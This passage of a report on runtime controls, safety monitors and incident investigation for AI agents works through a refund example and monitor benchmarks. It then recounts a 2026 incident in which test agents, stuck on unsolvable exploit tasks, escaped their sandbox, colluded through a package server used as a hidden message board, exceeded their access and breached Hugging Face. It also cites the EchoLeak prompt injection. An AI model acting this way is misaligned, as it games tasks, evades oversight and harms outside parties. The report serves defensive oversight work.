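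Anthropic reduces the cost of these checks by using two stages. A fast filter answers with a single token, and only the calls it flags go to a slower stage, where the model reasons before deciding. The filter alone would block 8.5% of harmless calls and miss 6.6% of the 52 dangerous ones. The slower stage clears most of the harmless calls that the filter flagged, but also some of the dangerous ones, so the two stages together block 0.4% of harmless calls and miss 17% of dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns of a possible small effect on speed and cost but gives no figure.

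### Approving or halting one piece of work

A control on a transaction needs to connect the proposed call with what came before. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, express such a rule as a function with four inputs:

$$\text{probability of a violation} = f(\text{agent},\ \text{path so far},\ \text{proposed action},\ \text{state of the organization})$$

For event 6, the agent is the support agent, the path is events 1 to 5, the proposed action is a refund of 45 euros, and the relevant state is the amount the shop owes on order B. Ordinary access control is the special case in which the path makes no difference. The standard policy engines companies use for access control decide each request independently, as the five-plane paper points out, so other software has to collect the path and supply it to them.

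The path matters for data as well as money. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. The shop may permit each action on its own but want to block the email once the agent has read the file. The review also describes a trade-off in where to put the control. A control close to the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce a decision, while one close to the resource has more power but less information. For order B, only the provider has a record of the first payment, so a control in the harness has to request that record before applying a rule about the order.

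A supervisor could also approve work at this level, confirming one plan instead of four separate calls: 40 euros for A, 45 for B and 30 for C, each paid once. The control can then compare every call with the plan. Event 6 falls outside the plan unless the provider confirms that the first attempt failed.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people approve single requests out of habit. Plans may also contain more to disagree with, so the gap alone is weak evidence of habit.

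The same article describes a more convincing experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been careless because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic sells the product that performed better. Still, the drop during a session is a good reason to ask people fewer, larger questions.

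### Three rules for the refund

Suppose the shop tries three rules, each by itself. No call may exceed 50 euros, the agent may never pay more than the shop owes on an order, and no session may pay out more than 150 euros. Two of these rules depend on whether the shop counts the timed-out call as paid. The table shows the total that each rule would check, including the proposed payment:

| Proposed payment | Call limit of 50 | Order rule, timeout counts as paid | Order rule, timeout counts as unpaid | Session limit of 150, timeout counts as paid | Session limit of 150, timeout counts as unpaid |
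|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 40 euros | Allow | 40 of 40: allow | 40 of 40: allow | 40: allow | 40: allow |
| B, 45 euros | Allow | 45 of 45: allow | 45 of 45: allow | 85: allow | 85: allow |
| B again, 45 euros | Allow | 90 of 45: **block** | 45 of 45: allow | 130: allow | 85: allow |
| C, 30 euros | Allow | 30 of 30: allow | 30 of 30: allow | 160: **block** | 115: allow |

The call limit allows all four payments. The order rule can stop the retry only if the timed-out call counts as paid. In that case, the shop pays the 115 euros it owes.

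The session limit blocks the legitimate refund for C after the duplicate refund for B has already gone out. The customer has received 45 euros too much for one order and is still owed 30 euros for another. A limit of 120 euros would have blocked only the retry, but only because these three orders happen to total 115 euros.

If the control counts the timed-out call as unpaid, neither the order rule nor the session limit is triggered. The control's total for the session is 115 euros, although 160 euros have left the shop's account.

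Counting every timeout as paid isn't right either. If the provider never received the first request, the order rule would refuse money that the customer is still owed. The shop can instead treat the unresolved amount as reserved and check:

$$\text{confirmed} + \text{unresolved} + \text{proposed} \leq \text{owed}$$

For event 6, that gives 0 + 45 + 45 = 90, which is more than 45. The control holds the retry and queries the provider about the first attempt. If the provider reports a payment, the 45 euros move to "confirmed" and the retry is unnecessary. If it reports a definite failure, the reservation lapses and the retry can go ahead.

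The harness has to record the reservation before it sends the call. Agents can make several calls at once, so if the control added up only finished payments, it would check each of two simultaneous refunds for order B against a total of zero. The harness therefore has to check the total and record the reservation in one step, using a single total that all its parts share.

### Limiting or ending a session

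Session controls can limit other things besides sums of money. *AgentWall* and *MCP Guardian* both limit how often an agent may make calls, which requires only a counter. Claude Code counts blocked actions, and after three in a row, or 20 in one session, it stops the model and asks the user to step in. If no user is present, it ends the process.

Ending a session can itself do damage. If the harness stops the support agent after event 5, the refund for B is in doubt and the refund for C has not begun. Pausing is usually safer because the session can resume once someone has checked it. If the harness has to end the session, it should first record which transactions are still open.

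Some session controls run only after the actions they examine. When a sub-agent finishes, Claude Code's classifier reviews everything the sub-agent did before the main agent receives the result. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the result. The warning can stop the main agent from relying on bad work, but it cannot undo a command that the sub-agent has already run.

A session limit also covers only one session. A customer who opens three chats could receive up to 150 euros in each, so the shop may also need to limit the total for each customer or payment key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies the lack of limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the two main gaps in existing systems.

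### How false alarms add up

A check that is wrong only once in 1,000 calls sounds reliable. But a long session gives it many chances to be wrong. If a control raises a false alarm with probability *p* on each harmless event, and the errors are independent of one another, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* events is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The term in brackets is the chance that one event passes without a false alarm, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all of them do. With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 1,000, the result is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The table adds two measured rates, Anthropic's 0.4% and the 1.2% that Nian and colleagues report for 500 harmless calls:

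| False alarms per event | At least one in 10 events | In 100 events | In 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 1.2% | 11% | 70% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the risk of a needless interruption at 1% for a session of 1,000 events, the false-alarm rate per event would have to be about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. False alarms also add up across many short sessions. At a rate of 0.1% per event, a shop with 5,000 refund chats a day, each with ten events, would needlessly interrupt about 50 of them.

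In practice, errors are rarely independent. If a control wrongly flags a harmless command that an agent uses repeatedly, a few sessions will have dozens of false alarms and most will have none. The average number of alarms stays the same, but fewer sessions are affected than the formula predicts.

An alarm's effect matters as much as its frequency. In Claude Code, a blocked call goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent can look for another way to do the task. Anthropic chose this design because ending the session at every false alarm would make long tasks impractical. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4% of calls, fewer than one in 10,000 sessions of 1,000 calls would reach the limit of three in a row by error. The real figure is probably higher, because an agent that has a harmless call refused is likely to try something similar next. At that rate, a session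 of 5,000 checked calls would produce 20 false alarms on average, enough to reach the per-session limit even if the agent did nothing wrong.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) shows the same effect in monitors that look for errors in a model's written reasoning. In one version, the monitor judged the reasoning step by step, and the whole text counted as faulty if it flagged any step. The weakest monitor, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrongly flagged 82% of the sound texts, while Claude Fable 5 flagged 3%. Averaged over all monitors, balanced accuracy (the mean of the success rates on faulty and sound texts) was 61.4% for step-by-step judging and 63.7% for judging the finished text. The finished text also included the conclusion, so it is unclear how much of this small difference came from judging in steps.

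### Judging one message or the whole session

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why the company no longer relies on checking single actions. OpenAI had given a limited group of its staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not anticipated, and OpenAI paused access. In one case, each step could look acceptable by itself, but nobody would have approved the combined result.

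OpenAI then added a monitor that reads the whole session as it runs. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can resume the work if the alarm was false. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were of low severity. OpenAI's account explains the design well but gives little evidence of how well the monitor works, because it includes no counts or false-alarm rate and the model did not necessarily repeat the same behavior in the replays.

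*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a benchmark of about 6,200 records of conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. Some records contain a harmful goal that the user has spread over several requests, usually about seven. Others contain a harmful instruction planted in a tool result. The researchers gave monitors different parts of each record and allowed them to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations.

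They also asked whether the first flag came at a useful moment. To count as timely, it had to fall between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the tool call that completed the goal. In one conversation of 72 messages, numbered from 0, that period ran from message 25 to message 68. With Gemma 4, an open model from Google, as the monitor, the results were:

| What the monitor reads and judges | Goal spread over requests: flagged | Flagged in time | Planted instruction: flagged | Flagged in time |
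|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The whole conversation, judged for its overall intent | 96% | 17% | No usable setting | No usable setting |
| The whole conversation, but judging only the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |

Reading the whole conversation so far clearly helps when the harm is spread across it. But judging the conversation's overall intent failed completely on planted instructions, where even the strictest setting flagged 63% of harmless conversations. The best approach overall was to read the whole conversation but judge only one action. For order B, the monitor would read the whole chat and judge whether the agent should send this refund now.

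Most of the untimely flags on spread-out goals came too early, often at a preparatory step. An early flag may still prevent the harm, but it also interrupts work that isn't yet harmful. The timing figures are somewhat optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold on the same data they used for scoring. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the share of spread-out goals flagged in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

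The harmful goals came from a 2025 study by Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues, which scored monitors on the accumulated stream of user requests and counted any flag up to the decisive request as a success. Even cheap models did well on this test. Pramod and colleagues ran the study's prompts on their own benchmark, and the simplest prompt flagged 94% of the spread-out goals. On planted instructions, however, it was barely better than chance at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, so a monitor that works for one kind of misuse may be useless for another.

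With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent declined at the first harmful step. All of these numbers come from artificial conversations in which Gemma wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools, so rates in real use could be quite different.

Reading the whole conversation before every decision takes a lot of computation because each reading repeats most of the one before. Storing the complete input of every model call involves the same repetition. A shop could reduce the computation by checking most calls with fixed rules and reading the full conversation only before calls that move money.

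## Reconstructing an incident from complete and incomplete records

Suppose no control stopped the second refund for order B, and the next day the shop's bookkeeper notices that the shop paid out 160 euros when it owed 115. Finding out how this happened takes seven steps: preserve the records, fix the time window, align the clocks, join the records by identifier, attribute each action to agents and people, compare the result with counterpart records, and only then look for causes.

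### The seven steps with every record available

The shop first preserves the records, because some expire on their own and others change as soon as the agent runs again. It suspends automatic deletion and copies the harness log, the memory files, the settings and the rules in force. It records each copy's hash and who made it, and asks the payment provider and the model's provider to keep what they have. Activity logs may leave out some of what the shop needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends also keeping details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Here, that means the sum owed on each order.

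The time window has to cover more than the payments. All ten events happened within a few minutes, but the cause may be older, such as a memory note from Monday or last week's harness update. Investigators usually start with the session and widen the window whenever a record refers to something outside it. They keep it open until they know the outcome of every refund.

Aligning the clocks can change the story. Suppose the provider's clock runs ahead of the harness's clock by an unknown amount *d*. The provider must have paid each confirmed refund after the harness sent the call and before the confirmation came back, so:

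$$t_{\text{ledger}} - t_{\text{result}} \leq d \leq t_{\text{ledger}} - t_{\text{call}}$$

The harness sent the call for A at 10:02:10 and received the confirmation at 10:02:12, while the ledger gives 10:03:51. That puts *d* between 99 and 101 seconds, and refund C gives the same range. The last column subtracts 100 seconds from the ledger's times:

| Refund | Call (harness clock) | Result (harness clock) | Payment (ledger clock) | Payment, corrected |
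|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:02:10 | 10:02:12, confirmed | 10:03:51 | 10:02:11 |
| B, first call | 10:02:15 | 10:02:45, timeout | 10:03:56 | 10:02:16 |
| B, second call | 10:02:50 | 10:02:52, confirmed | 10:04:31 | 10:02:51 |
| C | 10:02:56 | 10:02:58, confirmed | 10:04:37 | 10:02:57 |

The provider made the first payment for B about a second after the first call, so a status check before the retry would have prevented the double refund. Without the correction, that payment seems to come 64 seconds after the confirmation of the second call. The shop would then conclude that the provider had been slow and that a status check would have found nothing.

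Joining the records is quick if they include the identifiers. The session identifier groups the ten events, the call identifiers match each call to its result, and the order number links the calls to the ledger. Order B has two calls and two payments under one number, and the corrected times show which payment belongs to which call.

To attribute event 6, the shop follows the chain of authority from the customer's single request for order B to the shop's payment key. It also identifies the model release that proposed the second refund and the rule that allowed it. It is easier to lose track of this chain when several agents are involved. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records agent B's call to an outside service but not that agent A had assigned the task, so an investigator would not see who started the work.

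The comparison with the ledger should go in both directions. The agent's log has three confirmed refunds worth 115 euros, and the ledger has four payments worth 160 euros, so one payment of 45 euros has no confirmation in the log. In the other direction, every payment in the ledger matches a call in the log, which makes it very unlikely that an employee or a thief with the payment key sent the unconfirmed payment.

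The provider received two requests and paid each one once, so the shop needs to find out why the agent sent the second request and why nothing stopped it. If the shop had looked for causes before making this comparison, it might instead have asked why the provider paid twice for one request.

### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into three kinds, borrowing from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes instead of a single one. System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training, its standing instructions and its harness. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent had in the particular situation. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled that situation. They come closest to the incident in time, but system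 and contextual factors usually cause them.

| Kind of cause | Possible example in the refund case | Information that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The harness changes "timeout" into "Refund failed, please try again" | Standing instructions, harness logs, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factor | The provider's answer gets lost on the way | User messages, outside content the model read, the tool's version, state and errors |
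| Cognitive error | The model treats an unknown outcome as a failure | Recorded reasoning, the model's responses and actions, times and identifiers |

The information in the last row can help with all three kinds. Ezell and colleagues do not link user messages or outside content to cognitive errors. That seems too strict, because one has to see a message to tell whether a model misread it.

They further divide cognitive errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, and stress that these terms describe visible behavior and don't imply a human-like mind. In event 6, the model may have overlooked the timeout, taken it to mean that no money had moved, or recognized the risk and repeated the refund anyway. It may also have planned a status check but called the wrong tool. An investigator would need the recorded reasoning, which may be incomplete, to determine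 which of these happened.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Public reports describe the attack but contain no activity logs, no recorded reasoning and few details of Microsoft's defenses. Nobody can determine from these reports whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or identified it as suspicious and complied anyway. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, but outsiders would need the same information to judge whether the fix was adequate.

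### Why running the agent again proves little

The shop could look for the cause by giving the agent the same chat again and watching what it does. It would need a simulated payment provider, since a real one would pay again. It would also need the same model version, settings, harness code and tool state, which is why Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep all of these.

Even a perfect copy may behave differently, because a language model's output is usually partly random. Suppose the model repeats the refund in 30% of runs from this input. A single rerun then has a 70% chance of missing the second refund that really happened, and the chance that five reruns all miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Conversely, if the log lacked event 6, a rerun that produced a second refund would show that the agent could issue one, but wouldn't establish that it had done so in the original run.

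Reruns can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated environment at 24 points and checked by hash that every restored copy matched the saved one. They replaced the model with a fixed script, so the only randomness came from tool calls, which were set to fail 5% or 20% of the time. When every restart began from the same random seed, five restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases at the 5% failure rate and in 20 of 24 at the 20% rate.

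The saved state did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers, so the restored copies had different tool failures from the original. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position as well, all 24 cases matched. The final grade had been the same throughout because the script retried until it succeeded, so comparing only the outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

An incident is also harder to reconstruct when another company hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three saved requests to a hosted model with the same text and seed. This gave them four calls to compare, and none of the new answers matched the original. A model on servers they controlled reproduced all 34 calls tested. Four calls is a very small sample, and the hosting service may have ignored the seed, but a shop that rents its model would have the same difficulty.

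Reruns are more useful for comparing two versions of the history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose restoring the same state many times, changing one thing in what the agent sees and comparing how it continues. They describe four kinds of change:

| Change to the history | Version for order B |
|---|---|
| Repair an error | Replace "Refund failed, please try again" with "payment status unknown" |
| Give the same words a different source | Move "just do it again" from the customer's message to a tool result |
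| Substitute neutral text of the same length | Replace the customer's remark with one about the weather |
| Insert an error | Add a false failure message to the refund for A |

If the agent repeated the refund in 14 of 20 runs with the original message and in 3 of 20 with the repaired one, the shop would have good reason to change the message, even without proof that the original caused event 6.

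The second kind of change also shows why a record must keep the source of each passage. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers moved identical wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and messages from users, tools or memory. Changing the source raised the rate of open correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

### Removing one record at a time

Real investigations rarely have every record. The table shows how the reconstruction of the refund case changes when only one record is missing. "Probable" means the remaining records fit more than one account but favor one. "Open" means they don't favor any.

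| Missing record | What happened? | How often did the provider pay for B? | On whose authority? | Why did the agent repeat the refund? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Known | Twice | Known | Probable |
| Call results | Known, from the ledger | Twice | Known | Probable, but weaker |
| Order identifier | Probable | Probably twice | Probable | Probable |
| Session identifier | Payments known, the chat only probable | Twice | Probable | Probable, but weaker |
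| Payment ledger | Requests known, payments partly | Open: once or twice | Known | Probable |
| Approval record | Known | Twice | Probable | Probable |
| Model's input | Known | Twice | Known | Open |

Even with every record, the last question has only a probable answer. Investigators can confirm that the reply was lost, but they have to infer the model's reason for retrying from its recorded reasoning and from reruns.

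If the call results are missing, along with the copies of them in the model's later inputs, the ledger still proves both payments. The harness sent the second call for B 35 seconds after the first, while the other gaps between calls were 5 and 6 seconds. If the harness waits 30 seconds for an answer, a timeout is the most likely cause. But the provider might also have taken 30 seconds to return an error, or the model might have ignored a slow confirmation.

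If both logs contain only amounts and times, without an order identifier, the shop has to match payments to orders by amount. In this chat, 45 euros matches only order B. If the customer had also returned something from another order for 45 euros, the same four payments could all be correct.

**Session identifier.** Without it, the order number still leads to both calls and both payments. But the customer may have had two chats open and asked for the refund in each, prompting both calls. In that case, the second agent never saw a timeout. The shop would have to prevent duplicates across chats, and a better timeout message would not help. Timing and the wording of the chats may make one explanation more likely, but they cannot replace the identifier.

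**Payment ledger.** The agent's log has three confirmed refunds and one unresolved call. If it contains every refund call, the total must lie within these limits:

$$115 \leq \text{total paid} \leq 115 + 45 = 160$$

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* claims more generally that partial evidence can put reliable limits on what a system may have done. It supports this with an argument about the design, not a formal proof. In the refund case, the upper limit no longer holds if the log is missing even one call. The customer's bank statement could settle the question without the ledger.

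The records contain no approval entry for the second refund, so they don't show how it was authorized. The shop knows that a rule allowed refunds of up to 50 euros, so the harness probably let this one through automatically. But a supervisor may have clicked "retry", which would change who authorized the refund and part of why it happened. Nian and colleagues point out that their measure of how many phases of a run the log covers cannot distinguish a phase that never took place from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase.

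They also describe a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's email. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules from the beginning or found a way around them.

**Model's input.** The shop can still say what the agent did and how much it cost. It cannot tell whether the model read "timeout" or an instruction to try again, and it has no original text to use in reruns. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much this kind of loss matters. They collected 220 failed runs in a benchmark called TraceElephant and had a language model search each record for the step that decided the failure and the agent or component responsible:

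| Available records | Correct agent or component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without run metadata, such as the agents' settings and the system's design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The missing material mattered much more for finding the step than for naming the agent. Likewise, in the refund case, the support agent is easy to identify without the model's input, but the reason for event 6 is not.

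Two gaps can be far worse than either alone. If the shop lacked both the ledger and the call results, it would have four requests and no evidence that any money moved, so the total could be anything from 0 to 160 euros.

### Recovering authorship from the text itself

Agents' work often ends up in an email, a report or a support ticket without its log. Nian and colleagues describe a method for such cases called implicit execution tracing. While each agent writes, the software uses a secret key to slightly shift the agent's choice of words. The shift is too small for a reader to notice, but someone with the keys can later test which agent's pattern fits each passage.

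In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test, the researchers removed all agent identifiers, and the method identified the right agent in 22% to 24% of cases, while the methods they compared it with reached 0% to 4%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the result of the harder test may be no better than chance, depending on how the researchers computed the score.

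The operator has to switch the method on before the incident, and it works only on text that the agents wrote. If the shop had used several agents, the method could show which one told the customer that the refunds were complete, but not which one called the payment tool or whether the call was allowed. Nian and colleagues do not claim that it can check compliance with rules or repair an altered record.

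### Naming the agent and finding the step

Reading a log of several hundred steps takes a person hours, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. Much of this work builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Each run is labeled with the agent responsible for the failure and the step where the decisive error occurred, and a model must name both from the log.

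The agent is much easier to name than the step because one agent acts many times. In the refund case, a model that always answered "the support agent" would score 100% on naming the agent, but the shop would learn nothing from it. The useful answer is event 6, or an earlier event that led to it.

Early results on such tasks were poor. *AgenTracer* reported in 2025 that the accuracy of reasoning models was generally below 10%. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models on part of Who&When. The short logs had 9 steps on average and the long ones 29:

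| Model | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

On long logs, the best model named the right agent in about four cases out of five and the right step in about two out of five. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long logs, so the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in the last column is a single log. The task is difficult partly because Who&When contains the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of its cases lack enough information for a reliable answer.

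Zheng and colleagues also found that the internal activity of small open models contains more information about the failing step than their answers do. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of one such model, Qwen 7B. The classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. They trained the classifier on labeled cases from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned where errors tend to occur in these logs.

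Scores fall further on longer records. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Half of the decisive errors occurred at least 48 steps before the end of the run. Five existing methods, all using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, found the exact step where the decisive error occurred in 3% to 13% of runs.

Zhang and colleagues then built their own method, which summarizes each part of the log, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and looks up the instructions that agents had given one another. It then checks whether the error was already in an instruction or first appeared when another agent carried it out. The method found the exact step in 24% of runs, came within five steps in 37%, and named the responsible role in 51%. That 51% is only 11 percentage points more than always naming the most common role for each type of task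 would have scored. On a smaller set of 200 runs, the best results were 31.5% for the step, with the model Kimi K3, and 64.5% for the role, with GPT-5.6 Sol.

People find this hard too. When two annotators labeled the same run in LongRCA Bench, they chose the same role in 66% of cases and the same step in 40%. In 38% of cases, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. Experts then settled the disagreements, but a model that disagrees with the final label may still have a defensible answer.

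Part of the disagreement comes from how "decisive error" is defined. Suppose a second agent has to check every refund, and it approves event 6. Under the rules of LongRCA Bench, the decisive error is the support agent's proposal, which introduced the mistake. Under TraceElephant's, it would be the checking agent's approval, because that agent's job was to catch such mistakes and it missed the last chance. Both answers are reasonable, but they point to different agents and different steps, so an investigator should choose a definition before asking a model to apply it.

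Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by creating failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* does this by replaying a successful run up to a certain point and inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps a case only if the inserted error makes the run fail. This produced 12,326 failed runs, which average only 7.5 steps according to Zhang and colleagues. Inserted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

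Letting the model run tests while it diagnoses a failure can help, but the gain varies. On TraceElephant, rerunning the system from suspected steps raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%, while accuracy in identifying the responsible agent barely changed. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, in which a model can run code and tests while it investigates failed programming tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its best version scored 0.833, close to the 0.929 between people. But AutoTriage sorts failures by type of cause, such as a mistake by the agent or a defect in the task, which is much coarser than identifying the step that went wrong. Weaker models attributed failures to the task too often.

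Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise a more basic objection to any method that only reads the log. A model may flag that the agent skipped a status check before the failed refund, but the agent may skip that check in successful refunds too. The log of one failure cannot show whether the skipped check caused it. A shop could still use a model to pick five or ten suspicious steps out of several hundred, then compare them with successful sessions and test the most likely causes by changing the history and running the agent again.

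## What the records showed in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face had records of the break-in and OpenAI had records of the agents, but until July 20 neither company knew they were investigating the same incident.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a given software weakness. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and could install software only from Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. They noticed one another's activity on the package server and began using the server as a message board. They also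 used it to reach the internet, and on July 11 they entered Hugging Face's production systems.

Investigators worked from four bodies of records:

| Records | Unit | Amount | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's reconstruction | Recovered action | About 17,600, in about 6,280 clusters | No sign of which model was acting |
| OpenAI's system records | Alert, request or account change | About 70 key events published | Nobody had connected the early alerts |
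| Agent transcripts | Session (one agent's run) | About 1,300 | Small parts missing, no times for single actions |
| Message board | Message or file | Over 70,000 | Writers and readers had to be found in the transcripts |

None of these records had a single identifier for the whole attack on Hugging Face, so investigators had to group the activity afterwards. Hugging Face sorted actions into clusters, while the outside investigators at OpenAI used a language model to label which agents took part.

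### Hugging Face's log of actions

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reports that the company's monitoring uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that several signals together revealed the intrusion. The attack ran over a weekend, and one of the company's remedies is to page a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

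Hugging Face then had AI models read a log of more than 17,000 events, which gave it a timeline in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first were no use because the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own servers. Any company that expects to analyze its logs this way should probably test a model on logs of real attacks before an incident.

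A fuller timeline followed in late July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its scope: the recovered actions run from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the totals per day:

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox, setting up remote control |
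| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through servers and networks |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

The total of 17,613 actions includes 4,914 (28%) from the first two days, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face could include these because it worked from logs the attackers had left on an outside code sandbox. If it had used only records from its own servers, its account would probably have started on July 11.

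The starting point also determines how long the intrusion seems to have lasted. Hugging Face later corrected its wording on this, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure only from July 11 to July 13.

The two companies' timelines differ in places. Dubach reports that the first recovered command with full control of an outside sandbox dates from 04:01 on July 9. OpenAI's table lists the first confirmed access of this kind at 11:34. If both entries refer to the same sandbox, the timelines differ by seven and a half hours. Perhaps each company listed the earliest command it could confirm from its own records.

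Hugging Face could describe the attackers' actions in great detail but could not identify the attackers. On July 16 it knew that an agent system, apparently built on a harness for security research, had carried out the attack. It thought the model might be a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open one without any. Both guesses were wrong. The agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol with some safeguards switched off for testing. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's disclosure as the victim's view, which OpenAI completed with its own statement on July 21.

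OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's later timeline (Fortune, 2026), so the points on which it agrees with OpenAI's report are less strongly confirmed than they would be by two separate investigations.

### The signals OpenAI had before July 19

OpenAI's list of key events begins on April 20, when an agent first wrote a file to the package server. On May 12, an agent left the first message there, asking for a file missing from its task. People at OpenAI noticed parts of what followed:

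| Date | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| June 27 | An alert about an agent scanning the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
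| July 5 | An alert after the package server failed | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control, and rebuilt the server |
| July 16 | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |

On June 27, responders found that agents were communicating through the package server and using it to get further into the network. Eight days later, another alert led to the much more serious finding that the server was compromised. Yet according to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that point that the board existed, or how much the communication between agents mattered.

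They repaired the flaw they knew about, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. A day later, agents were writing to the rebuilt server by a new method. Someone who had read the June and July findings together might have watched for a new board, though that is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The package server's records also made it hard to tell which agent had done what, because many test runs shared one login by design. After the repair, OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs. But the agents' new method needed no login, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

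Rebuilding the server also erased the old messages from the running system. OpenAI had preserved the compromised server's storage first, so its investigators could still examine it. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible, but OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and on June 27 the people who received one let the run continue.

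### How the two investigations met on July 20

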